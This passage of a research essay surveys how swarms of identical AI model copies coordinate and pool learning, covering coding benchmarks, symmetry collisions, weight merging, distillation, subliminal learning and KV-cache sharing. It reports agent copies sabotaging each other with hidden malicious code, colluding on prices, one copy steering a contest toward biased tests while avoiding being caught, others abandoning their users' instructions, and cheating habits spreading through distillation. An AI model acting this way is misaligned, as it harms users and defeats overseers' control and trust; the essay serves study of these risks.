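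The swarm did divide up the work by itself, though. Agents that started from the same prompt built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of vulnerability, and the swarm kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. The swarm and the independent agents had only 12 finds in common, so Anthropic regards the two searches as complementary. Still, those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found.

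### When one agent's work depends on another's

Anthropic then asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It tracked what fraction of pull requests the swarms merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, usually merged into the project's main version if it fits with the rest. Anthropic also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

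Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller fraction of their pull requests as their swarms grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because their agents rarely touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared a good deal of code and merged most of its changes.

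Sonnet 5's agents were copies too, so its result suggests that copies don't necessarily fail in the way the older models did. But merging is a weak test of coordination, because a change can fit with the rest of the code and still make the game worse. All the games were poor, with baffling interfaces and unplayable speeds. Anthropic also tried letting the agents form their own teams, prescribing the teams and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but the choice made little difference.

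In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems, running on models of the GPT-4o generation, that failed on 41 to 87% of their tasks. With six expert annotators, they sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: poor design of the system or its instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. They doubted that better models alone would fix the problem, but their own workflow changes raised success by at most 15.6%.

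Many of the failures on that list have nothing to do with the agents being alike. An agent can lose track of a conversation or declare a task finished too early no matter which model its partner is. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the 14 failures (repeating a step, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

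*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of coordination, with 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent works on its own machine and sees only its own assignment, but the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair passes only if both features work.

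Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Splitting the work doesn't have to lower success this much. In a later version, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three.

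The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced clashing edits but didn't make the pairs significantly more successful. Two agents would agree on which lines each could change but never discuss what values the code on those lines should use.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand to find out why. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32%, agents didn't do what they had promised, or promised things their partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as questions that got no answer. The first group casts doubt on Patel's expectation that copies will hardly ever misunderstand each other, because the receiving agent had the same weights as the sender and had the message in its context, yet didn't act on it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that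 this is partly because training teaches models to be wary of claims they can't verify, and an agent can't verify changes on a machine it has no access to.

By May 2026 the gap had narrowed. CooperBench (2026) reran the tasks with GPT-5.5 and found that a single agent passed 56% of them. Pairs that could see each other's code through git, the standard software for tracking versions of a program, passed 51%. Pairs with a leader, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad passed 61%. The improvement can't all be due to the newer model, since the original pairs couldn't see each other's code. On a subset of about 50 tasks, removing the shared scratchpad cut passes from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut them to 20.

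In almost a third of the pairs that had only git, both agents finished with identical code that was missing one of the two features. They had copied each other's changes until that feature disappeared. The identical code came from too much sharing, though it resembles the effect of correlated priors.

The pairs with a leader were also slower than a single agent, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds. The second agent finished in about two minutes, and the leader then spent another two fitting the pieces together. CooperBench has no token counts for these runs, so it is unclear whether five points of extra success were worth the extra computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that an agent gains less from a partner as it becomes more capable on its own.

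Larger projects have worked when somebody designed the organization carefully. The software company Cursor had hundreds of agents write over a million lines of code in a single codebase. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), Cursor ended up using planners and sub-planners to create tasks, workers to carry them out, and a judge to decide after each cycle whether the project was finished. Cursor was pleasantly surprised by the result, but the agents still needed regular fresh starts to keep them from drifting, and the company still considers coordination a hard problem. The planners and sub-planners are much like middle managers, as team theory would predict.

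### The symmetry problem

In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at the same moment. Each had to create and name a branch (a separate line of development) before starting work, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop". Even if the other 12 all chose different names, the effective number of names was only about 2.7. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, and several, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have discussed their plans with each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

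When agents make the same choice, the result may be only a nuisance, such as two branches with the same name, but it can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. People overload shared systems too, but they seldom all do it in the same way at once.

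In all these collisions, no agent had any indication that it should be the one to do something else. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that identical agents need random bits to act differently unless a label or some other difference breaks the symmetry.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, worked out how far randomness can take them. Suppose two copies each pick one of $K$ targets, without communicating, and choose target $k$ with probability $p_k$. They collide with probability

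$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 \ \geq\ \frac{1}{K}.$$

The sum is the one that defines the effective number of projects, and it is smallest when every target is equally likely. With eight targets, then, two copies pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time, whatever the model and however high the temperature. If they take two targets at each step, the chance of clearing all eight in four steps without a collision is at most

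$$\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27.$$

Real agents do worse than this bound because they don't spread their choices evenly. Yuan and colleagues had pairs of agents collect eight targets within ten steps, where an agent got a target only if its partner had picked a different one. At a temperature of zero, no pair finished. After each collision, both agents reasoned to the same new choice and collided again. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, since those names don't determine which agent should take which target. Asking each agent to predict its partner's move helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

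Giving pairs a fixed rule for using the labels raised their success rate from 72.7% with prediction to 99.3%. Each agent first worked out from the scene how the whole team should divide the targets, then took the part that went with its own role. For example, the Leader might take the first target on the list and the Follower the second. Being alike now helped the agents because both arrived at the same division. The agents ran on a fairly small open model and had only two roles to fill, but the same method should work in larger groups if each copy has its own number and knows what that number means.

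None of this shows that copies coordinate worse than people do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared copies with people in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave people and 16 language models simple tasks with many valid answers, such as naming a city. Some participants were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to, and others for giving a different one. Each model's partner was another copy of itself.

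Copies gave the same answer 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with only 4% for people. The 27% and 4% rates are roughly what would result if copies picked at random from about four equally popular answers and people from 25. The models often reasoned in writing that they should choose something obscure, but copies that reason the same way may choose the same obscure answer.

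The experiment also gives fairly direct evidence that the copies match because they are so similar. Matches became less common when Ballestero and colleagues paired different models or gave the copies different personas. Raising the temperature also reduced matches, though people were still better at giving different answers, even when the models ran at extreme temperatures. The models did better when instructed to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference.

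Copies of more capable models may coordinate better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies play one-round games and told them only that the other players ran on the same model. They compared each result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In a two-option game that rewards two players for differing, the benchmark is for each to toss a coin, which makes them differ half the time. Scores run from −1 for the worst possible result to +1 for the best, and 0 matches the benchmark. Several small open models scored below −0.5, which in the two-option game would mean that the copies differed less than a quarter of the time. But Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the benchmark in nearly every two-player game, including the kind that rewards differing. The researchers couldn't rule out that differences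 in how the companies run their models explain part of the gap. Because of the cost, they also didn't test those two models in larger groups, where the open models did much worse.

A lab can often avoid the problem with simple tools. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler without a manager. An agent claimed a task by saving a file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another task. Timing broke the tie, so it didn't matter that both agents had wanted the same task.

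This worked as long as there were many separate tasks to claim. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by giving each agent a random part of the kernel to compile, so that they hit different bugs. The fact that the agents were copies of one model probably wasn't the main cause, because sixteen different programmers running the same build would also have seen the same error first.

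### Pooling private facts

A group decision also depends on whether copies share what each has learned. Psychologists test this in people with "hidden profile" tasks. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each also knows one good thing about the second that nobody else knows. Each person sees the first candidate ahead by three to one, but together they know four good things about the second and only three about the first. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others give it due weight.

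Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, in which groups of four agents discussed a decision and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had enough information and ability to choose correctly, and their errors came from the discussion.

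Human groups fail at these tasks in much the same way, so being copies can't be the only cause. But sharing the same weights didn't prevent the failure either, and Mythos 5's lead suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem. Simply telling agents to trust their colleagues more wouldn't be safe. An agent has to believe a lone colleague who has decisive evidence but doubt one who contradicts everyone else, and at first the two can look the same. In a related experiment, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

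### Copies with conflicting orders

When copies have different goals, their behaviour depends on what each stands to gain. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Higher prices benefited every seller, so this is poor evidence of loyalty between copies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

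A third experiment put copies in direct conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and asked each to rewrite the Python program on it in another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

With every model, the copies quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The copies had identical weights but no common goal, because each one pursued its own instructions. A single message from whoever gave the instructions would have prevented the conflict, but in a large laboratory two people can easily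 give contradictory instructions without noticing.

The conflict ended very differently depending on the model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one copy locked out the others or the conflict didn't end. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce, typically removing their malicious code, explaining the misunderstanding and asking for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden program running in the background. But greater capability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy first won by force and only later restored the others' access.

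In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the matter with a contest between the versions they had written. The copy working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The other two accepted the result, handed over the codebase and abandoned their own users' instructions.

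## Whether copies can pool what they learn separately

The copies that fought over a server could settle the conflict with a few messages, because each only needed to learn that the others had different orders. After a day of research, a copy has far more to pass on, such as why nine experiments on the learning rate failed. To share this with 999 other copies, a laboratory can have the copy write its findings down, or it can train them into the copy's weights and combine those with the others' weights. It can also train one model on another's output, or give the other copies the numbers that the first copy computed while it worked.

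### Notes and summaries

Copies can most easily pool what they learn by writing reports for each other, but the reports may take more context to read than a copy has. If the copies wrote 1,000 reports a day at 2,000 tokens each, a copy with a million-token context could fit only half of them, with no room left for its own work.

Summaries reduce how much the copies have to read. Suppose 100 copies each condense ten reports into a 2,000-token summary, and ten more copies each condense ten of those summaries to the same length. The ten final summaries make up a 20,000-token digest. The summarizers read 2.2 million tokens and the 1,000 copies that use the digest read another 20 million, for a total of about one-ninetieth of the two billion tokens the group would have read without summaries. However, the digest has room for only 20 tokens per report, which is enough for "Smaller steps early in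 training helped" but not for the reasons for nine failures.

Each finding also has to survive two rounds of summarizing. If a summarizer keeps a given finding with probability $q$, everyone hears of it with probability $q^2$, which is 81% for a finding that looks important ($q = 0.9$) and 9% for one that looks minor ($q = 0.3$). If people wrote the summaries, $q$ would vary with who read the report. Copies with the same weights and instructions have roughly the same $q$, so a result the model undervalues will probably be dropped wherever it enters the tree.

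Copies can also search the shared memory when they need something, instead of reading a digest. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent whose weights stayed fixed while it saved lessons from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as one that could only search a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The saved lessons remained useful when a different model used them. This is convenient for a laboratory, but a mixed group of models could use the same notes, so the method gives copies no special advantage.

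Search works only if the reader knows what to look for. A copy testing learning rates on data that contains a duplicated file has no reason to search for duplicated files. Some of what a copy knows may also never be written down. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes text as a "lossy projection" of a model's internal state, because the reader can't access what the model computed but didn't put into words.

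### Adding up changes in weights

A laboratory can train each copy further on its own day's work and then merge the results. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that all the copies started with, and $\theta_i$ the weights of copy $i$ after the extra training. The difference $v_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ is a task vector, a list of how far training moved each weight. The merged model has weights

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i,$$

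where $\alpha_i$ sets how much of copy $i$'s change to include. If every $\alpha_i$ is $1/k$, the result is the plain average of the $k$ models. Both ideas predate 2025: "model soups" averaged fine-tuned models in 2022, and researchers were adding task vectors by 2023. Merging needs no further training, so it costs almost nothing.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Training on the learning-rate experiments moves it to 0.70 in the first copy, while training on the data-loading work moves it to 0.34 in the second. Adding both changes (+0.20 and −0.16) to the starting weight gives 0.54, and averaging the two new weights gives 0.52. Either result is close to the starting value, so both copies lose most of what they had stored in that weight, a problem called interference. Averaging also weakens changes that don't conflict. If the second copy's weight had stayed at 0.50, the average would be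 0.60, which keeps only half of the first copy's change.

Some methods resolve conflicting changes by keeping only one side. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) summarizes one such method, TIES-Merging, which discards small changes, picks a direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example, it would set the weight to 0.70, keeping what the first copy learned and losing what the second did.

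Merging relies on the copies' common starting point. The position of a unit in a neural network has no inherent meaning, so one network might detect program code with its first unit and prose with its second, while a separately trained network does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging them produces two units that each half-detect code and prose. Copies avoid this because each weight has the same function in all of them when their training diverges. If the separate training is short, they also tend to stay in the same basin, a region of possible weights where the model performs well throughout, so weights between those of two good copies also work well. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that merging works well within a shared basin, but that its gains on large language models are less reliable.

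Training a copy for longer on its speciality can make it better at that speciality but harder to merge with other copies. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared specialist models after 256 and 2,048 steps of training. On language tasks, the longer training raised the specialists' average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the merged models' accuracy by at least 2.4 points with every merging method tested. Image models showed the same pattern.

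### How many models can merge

The largest study of this question is by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They started from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, trained nine specialists from each in subjects such as algebra, biology and programming, and tested 10,866 merged models. The average error on held-out text closely followed

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{k+b},$$

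where $k$ is the number of specialists merged, $b$ is a small constant, and $L_\infty$ and $A$ depend on the size of the model. Merging five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that came from merging all nine, and six gave about 90%. Scores on practical tests levelled off even sooner, after about three. The merged models came close to a single model trained on all the subjects together, at a tiny fraction of the computing cost, so within these limits merging works rather well.

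The formula follows from a short argument. Treat each specialist's change as a random draw with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. An equal merge moves the weights by the average of $k$ draws, which has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma/k$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss at the starting weights and $H$ its curvature, the expected loss is approximately

$$L(\theta_0) + g^\top\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^\top H\mu + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{2k}.$$

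The last term shrinks as the number of specialists grows. The rest is the loss of a model that has made only the average change, $\mu$. Merging many specialists therefore keeps what their changes have in common and dilutes what is unique to each.

Merging the weights of many copies dilutes a discovery that only one copy has made, which is the kind most worth sharing in a research swarm. In an equal merge of 1,000 copies, only a thousandth of that copy's change survives. Adding every change at full strength wouldn't solve the problem. If each of the other 999 copies moved a weight up or down by 0.2 at random, their changes would typically add up to about 6.3 in either direction, swamping a useful change of 0.2.

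Real changes are less random than this and don't all fall on the same weights, so the calculation exaggerates the problem. But none of these studies merged close to 1,000 models. Wang and colleagues extended one experiment to 16 subjects and found the same curve. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) tested merges of two to ten specialists, and performance stopped improving before the tenth.

### Synchronizing during training

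Interference tends to grow as copies train apart, so a laboratory can limit it by merging them more often. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, trains copies of a model on separate devices, such as phones, and regularly averages the results so that the data can stay on the devices. Developers now use a similar method to train large models across several sites without very fast connections between them.

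The best-known version is DiLoCo. Each of $M$ copies trains on its own part of the data for $H$ steps, after which the system computes their average change,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right).$$

It treats $\Delta$ as a gradient, a direction for adjusting the common weights, and adds momentum from earlier rounds. This gives better models than plain averaging. Every copy then resumes from the adjusted weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, let the copies train without waiting for each other. With eight copies exchanging each piece of the model every 24 steps, it matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. A model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with ordinary training, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

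Synchronizing less often seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports the perplexity of small language models, a measure of how badly they predict text. With two copies, perplexity was 34.1 when they synchronized at every step, 35.4 when they synchronized every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they synchronized every 512. With four copies, though, synchronizing every 128 steps gave 33.3, slightly better than synchronizing at every step, so the smaller differences may be noise. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related framework for models with more than 100 billion weights.

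In practice, this is the closest copies have come to continuously absorbing each other's learning, but the conditions are unusually favorable. The copies all have the same objective and train on the same kind of data, so their weight changes mostly point in the same direction. Copies that spend a day on different research questions have neither advantage. They also lack a ready-made training signal like the one a text corpus provides, where the correct next token is given at every step. Somebody has to decide what a copy should learn from nine failed experiments before any method can average the resulting weight changes.

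### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation skips the problem of matching weights, because it transfers behaviour. In the older form, a teacher model writes answers and a student trains on them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. Training then reduces the divergence

$$D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{y} p_S(y)\log\frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y)},$$

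where $p_S(y)$ and $p_T(y)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token $y$. The student gets corrections on the mistakes it really makes, whereas a student that only reads the teacher's answers may never see how to recover from an error of its own.

*MOPD* (2026) extends this to several teachers by sending each prompt to the specialist in its field, so a mathematics teacher grades the student's mathematics. *Branch and Consolidate* lists reports from DeepSeek and Nvidia among those that combine specialists into one model this way. Leading developers can therefore already pool separately learned skills, but they do so as a stage in building a model, with a handful of deliberately trained teachers.

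The student can also lose abilities during distillation. Nvidia guarded against this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered. A student that starts out too different from its teachers may not learn much from them. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights learned well from a finance teacher but struggled to learn from teachers for medicine and tool use. The remedy was to merge the teachers' task vectors and start distillation from the merged model.

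*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that on-policy distillation, the newer form, had no consistent advantage over a well-tuned version of the older form across four models and two mixes of tasks.

With 1,000 research copies as teachers, the hard part would be choosing the prompts. The copy that found the duplicated file answers most questions exactly as it did the day before, so a student would learn something new from it only through prompts where its answers have changed. To write those prompts, the laboratory must already know roughly what the copy learned, in which case it could put the lesson in a note instead.

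### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A strange exception is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction. The student becomes much more likely to choose cats when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model.

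A simplified version of their argument shows why copies are susceptible. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + v$, where $v$ is small. On any given input, their outputs differ by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $s = \eta J^\top J v$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Then

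$$v \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert Jv \rVert^2 \geq 0,$$

so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student trained from a different starting point has no such guarantee, because the same weight may do another job in it.

The effect is much stronger between copies than between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, but a student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect doesn't require a common starting point. With small Pythia models, 97% of training runs between identical models gave the student a stronger preference than any control run did, usually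 by about 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of runs did so, usually by less than one point.

Skills can pass this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. They then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The copy's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a control copy trained on the original model's answers to the same questions didn't improve. In another experiment, the teacher learned to imitate a small random network, which its student couldn't do at first. The student picked up part of the skill, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in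 the network's output, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

This is a weak way to pool research skills, because the laboratory can't choose what transfers and the students remained well below their teachers. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it vanished when they trained every weight. It also largely vanished when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

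Training on a copy's outputs deserves more attention as a way for faults to spread. Dubiński and colleagues trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model they had steered into cheating at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A laboratory that distils its copies' work back into their common base model could therefore pass on one copy's bad habit, even after filtering the data for any sign of it.

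### Passing internal states

Copies could also share what they learn without writing it out or training on it, by passing each other their KV caches. When a model reads, it stores numbers for every token at every layer so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for each new word. These numbers make up the KV cache (for "keys and values"), which is the model's working version of its context. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation. *What fully automated firms will look like* calls a transfer of this kind "lossless".

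A laboratory can share what one session has learned by copying its whole cache to another machine, which gives a second session everything the first had in its context. Combining what separate sessions have learned is harder. Deng and colleagues gave one copy of a small model a passage that contained the answer to a question, and gave another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered correctly 18% of the time, compared with 66.5% when it read the full passage. Replacing parts of its cache, even with very similar entries, destroyed its performance. But when it kept its own cache and could also consult the first copy's through a small trained adapter, it did as well as if it had read the full passage.

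*KVMARK* (2026) reports that such systems are consistently more accurate than those that communicate in text on mathematics, common-sense and programming tests. The reason for those gains is in doubt. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested it by sending the receiver the wrong cache, one that a copy had produced for a different question. On two standard benchmarks, with three sizes of Qwen model, this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that the system's developers had claimed. On a medical benchmark, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but sending the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having some well-formed cache, and hardly at all from what the other copy had worked out about the question.

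The result was different when the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the main model they tested answered every question correctly. With a cache of irrelevant pairs, it scored 23 to 25%, about what guessing would give. So caches can carry information between copies, though not always perfectly. One of the five models got only 84 to 86% right using the cache, but almost 100% when the facts were in its prompt as text.

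A second audit, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), likewise warns that good scores don't show that a message's content made the difference. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which the internal channel matched text but never beat it. These studies mostly used small models on short tasks, so an internal channel might help more between frontier models doing research. But so far there is little evidence that ordinary text is what holds copies back.

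Caches don't eliminate the computation needed for reading either. The model that Deng and colleagues used has only 1.5 billion weights, yet its cache takes up about 29 kilobytes per token. The cache for a 2,000-token report would take up about 57 megabytes, and caches for 1,000 such reports about 57 gigabytes. The receiver wouldn't have to process the reports, but it would still have to consult two million stored positions for every word it wrote. *KVMARK* describes a method that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions, but the result is again a summary, and people can't read it, which would matter to a laboratory that monitors its agents by reading their messages.

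### Learning on the job

Methods that change a model's weights usually don't run while the copies are working. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives good reasons for developers to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. If each conversation changed the model, malicious users could corrupt it, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

Researchers are trying to change this. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that updates an agent's weights as it works and replays earlier experiences so that it needs fewer new ones. On the one adversarial task they used, the agent did better on later scenarios and forgot less than when it kept the lessons in its context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that the two approaches work best together, because training can improve how an agent uses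 its saved experience. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights edits its own weights. They tested it by damaging the model and having it repair the fault. Downes thinks the paper may prove to be a turning point. However, checking whether a model has undone known damage is easier than checking whether it has absorbed a new research lesson correctly.

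Even if models become easy to update, testing won't automatically keep up. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is that the model loses its certification, because every benchmark report and safety review applies to one particular set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes the same point about a coding assistant that learns from its users and by its sixth month is no longer the model its developers evaluated. A laboratory that merged its copies' learning every night would have a new, untested model each day.

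In late 2026, how fast and how fully copies can pool their learning depends mostly on what they have learned. The copy that found the duplicated file can tell all the others in one sentence, and within a minute they can know everything important about it. But if a copy has become good at guessing which experiments will fail after months of work, it can write down some rules, which the others may or may not apply well. To give them the skill itself, the laboratory would have to collect examples, train the model further, check that it hadn't lost other abilities, and repeat the safety tests. That could take days or weeks, and the results on merging and distillation suggest that some of the skill would be lost.

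## What models of organizational learning say about fast sharing

When one copy in a swarm finds a duplicated file, it should tell the others within a minute. The case for reporting just as quickly that smaller training steps seem to help is less clear, because the others may drop whatever else they were trying. Theorists of organizations have studied this risk in human groups for decades, and several of their models are simple enough to adapt to a group whose members start out identical.

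### Learning from the handbook

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) imagined an organization that has to learn $m$ yes-or-no facts. Each of its $n$ members has a right opinion, a wrong one or none about each fact. The organization also has a code, its official beliefs and procedures, which works much like a staff handbook and starts out blank. In a swarm, the copies would be the members and the shared memory the code.

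In each period, the members and the code adjust to each other:

- Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that a member doesn't share, the member adopts it with probability $p_1$.
- The code learns from the members who have more facts right than it does. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code keeps its old position with probability $(1-p_2)^k$ and otherwise adopts theirs. Here $k$ is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.

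With $p_2 = 0.5$, for example, a majority of one changes the code half the time, and a majority of four changes it about 94% of the time. Nobody in the model runs an experiment or observes a fact directly, so the organization can only collect and spread true beliefs that some member already holds.

March ran the simulation 80 times at each setting, with 30 facts and 50 members. He drew the members' beliefs at random, so the average member began with ten facts right, ten wrong and no opinion on the other ten. Learning stopped once everybody agreed with the code, and by then the organization had more than 70% of the facts right at every setting he plotted. A well-organized group can therefore learn where its members couldn't have learned alone. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's original program, calls this one of his most important and least emphasized insights.

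When members learned faster from the code, they agreed sooner but ended up knowing less. The organization learned by far the most when the code changed quickly and the members changed slowly. A member usually gains by adopting the code's opinions, since the code is right about more facts than the average member. But the code can improve only while somebody disagrees with it. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact that 17 of the 50 members have right. With $p_1 = 0.9$, each of the 17 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still disagreeing after three periods, so the right answer has almost certainly vanished from the organization. With $p_1 = 0.1$, about 12 of them still have it right, and they have had three more chances to correct the code.

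March also tried mixing fast learners with slow ones. For any given average learning rate, the mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than one whose members all learned at the same rate. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast learners got most of the benefit, so members who could choose their own rate would have no reason to learn slowly. A laboratory can avoid this problem by telling some of its copies to read the shared memory only once a week.

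Moderate turnover also improved the code when members learned quickly, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover became essential when the facts could change. With a 2% chance per period that each fact would flip, an organization without recruits eventually did no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, the code stopped changing. A fresh copy of the same model would be a poor recruit because it arrives with the beliefs every other copy started with, whereas March's recruits brought new random beliefs.

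### Fifty identical members

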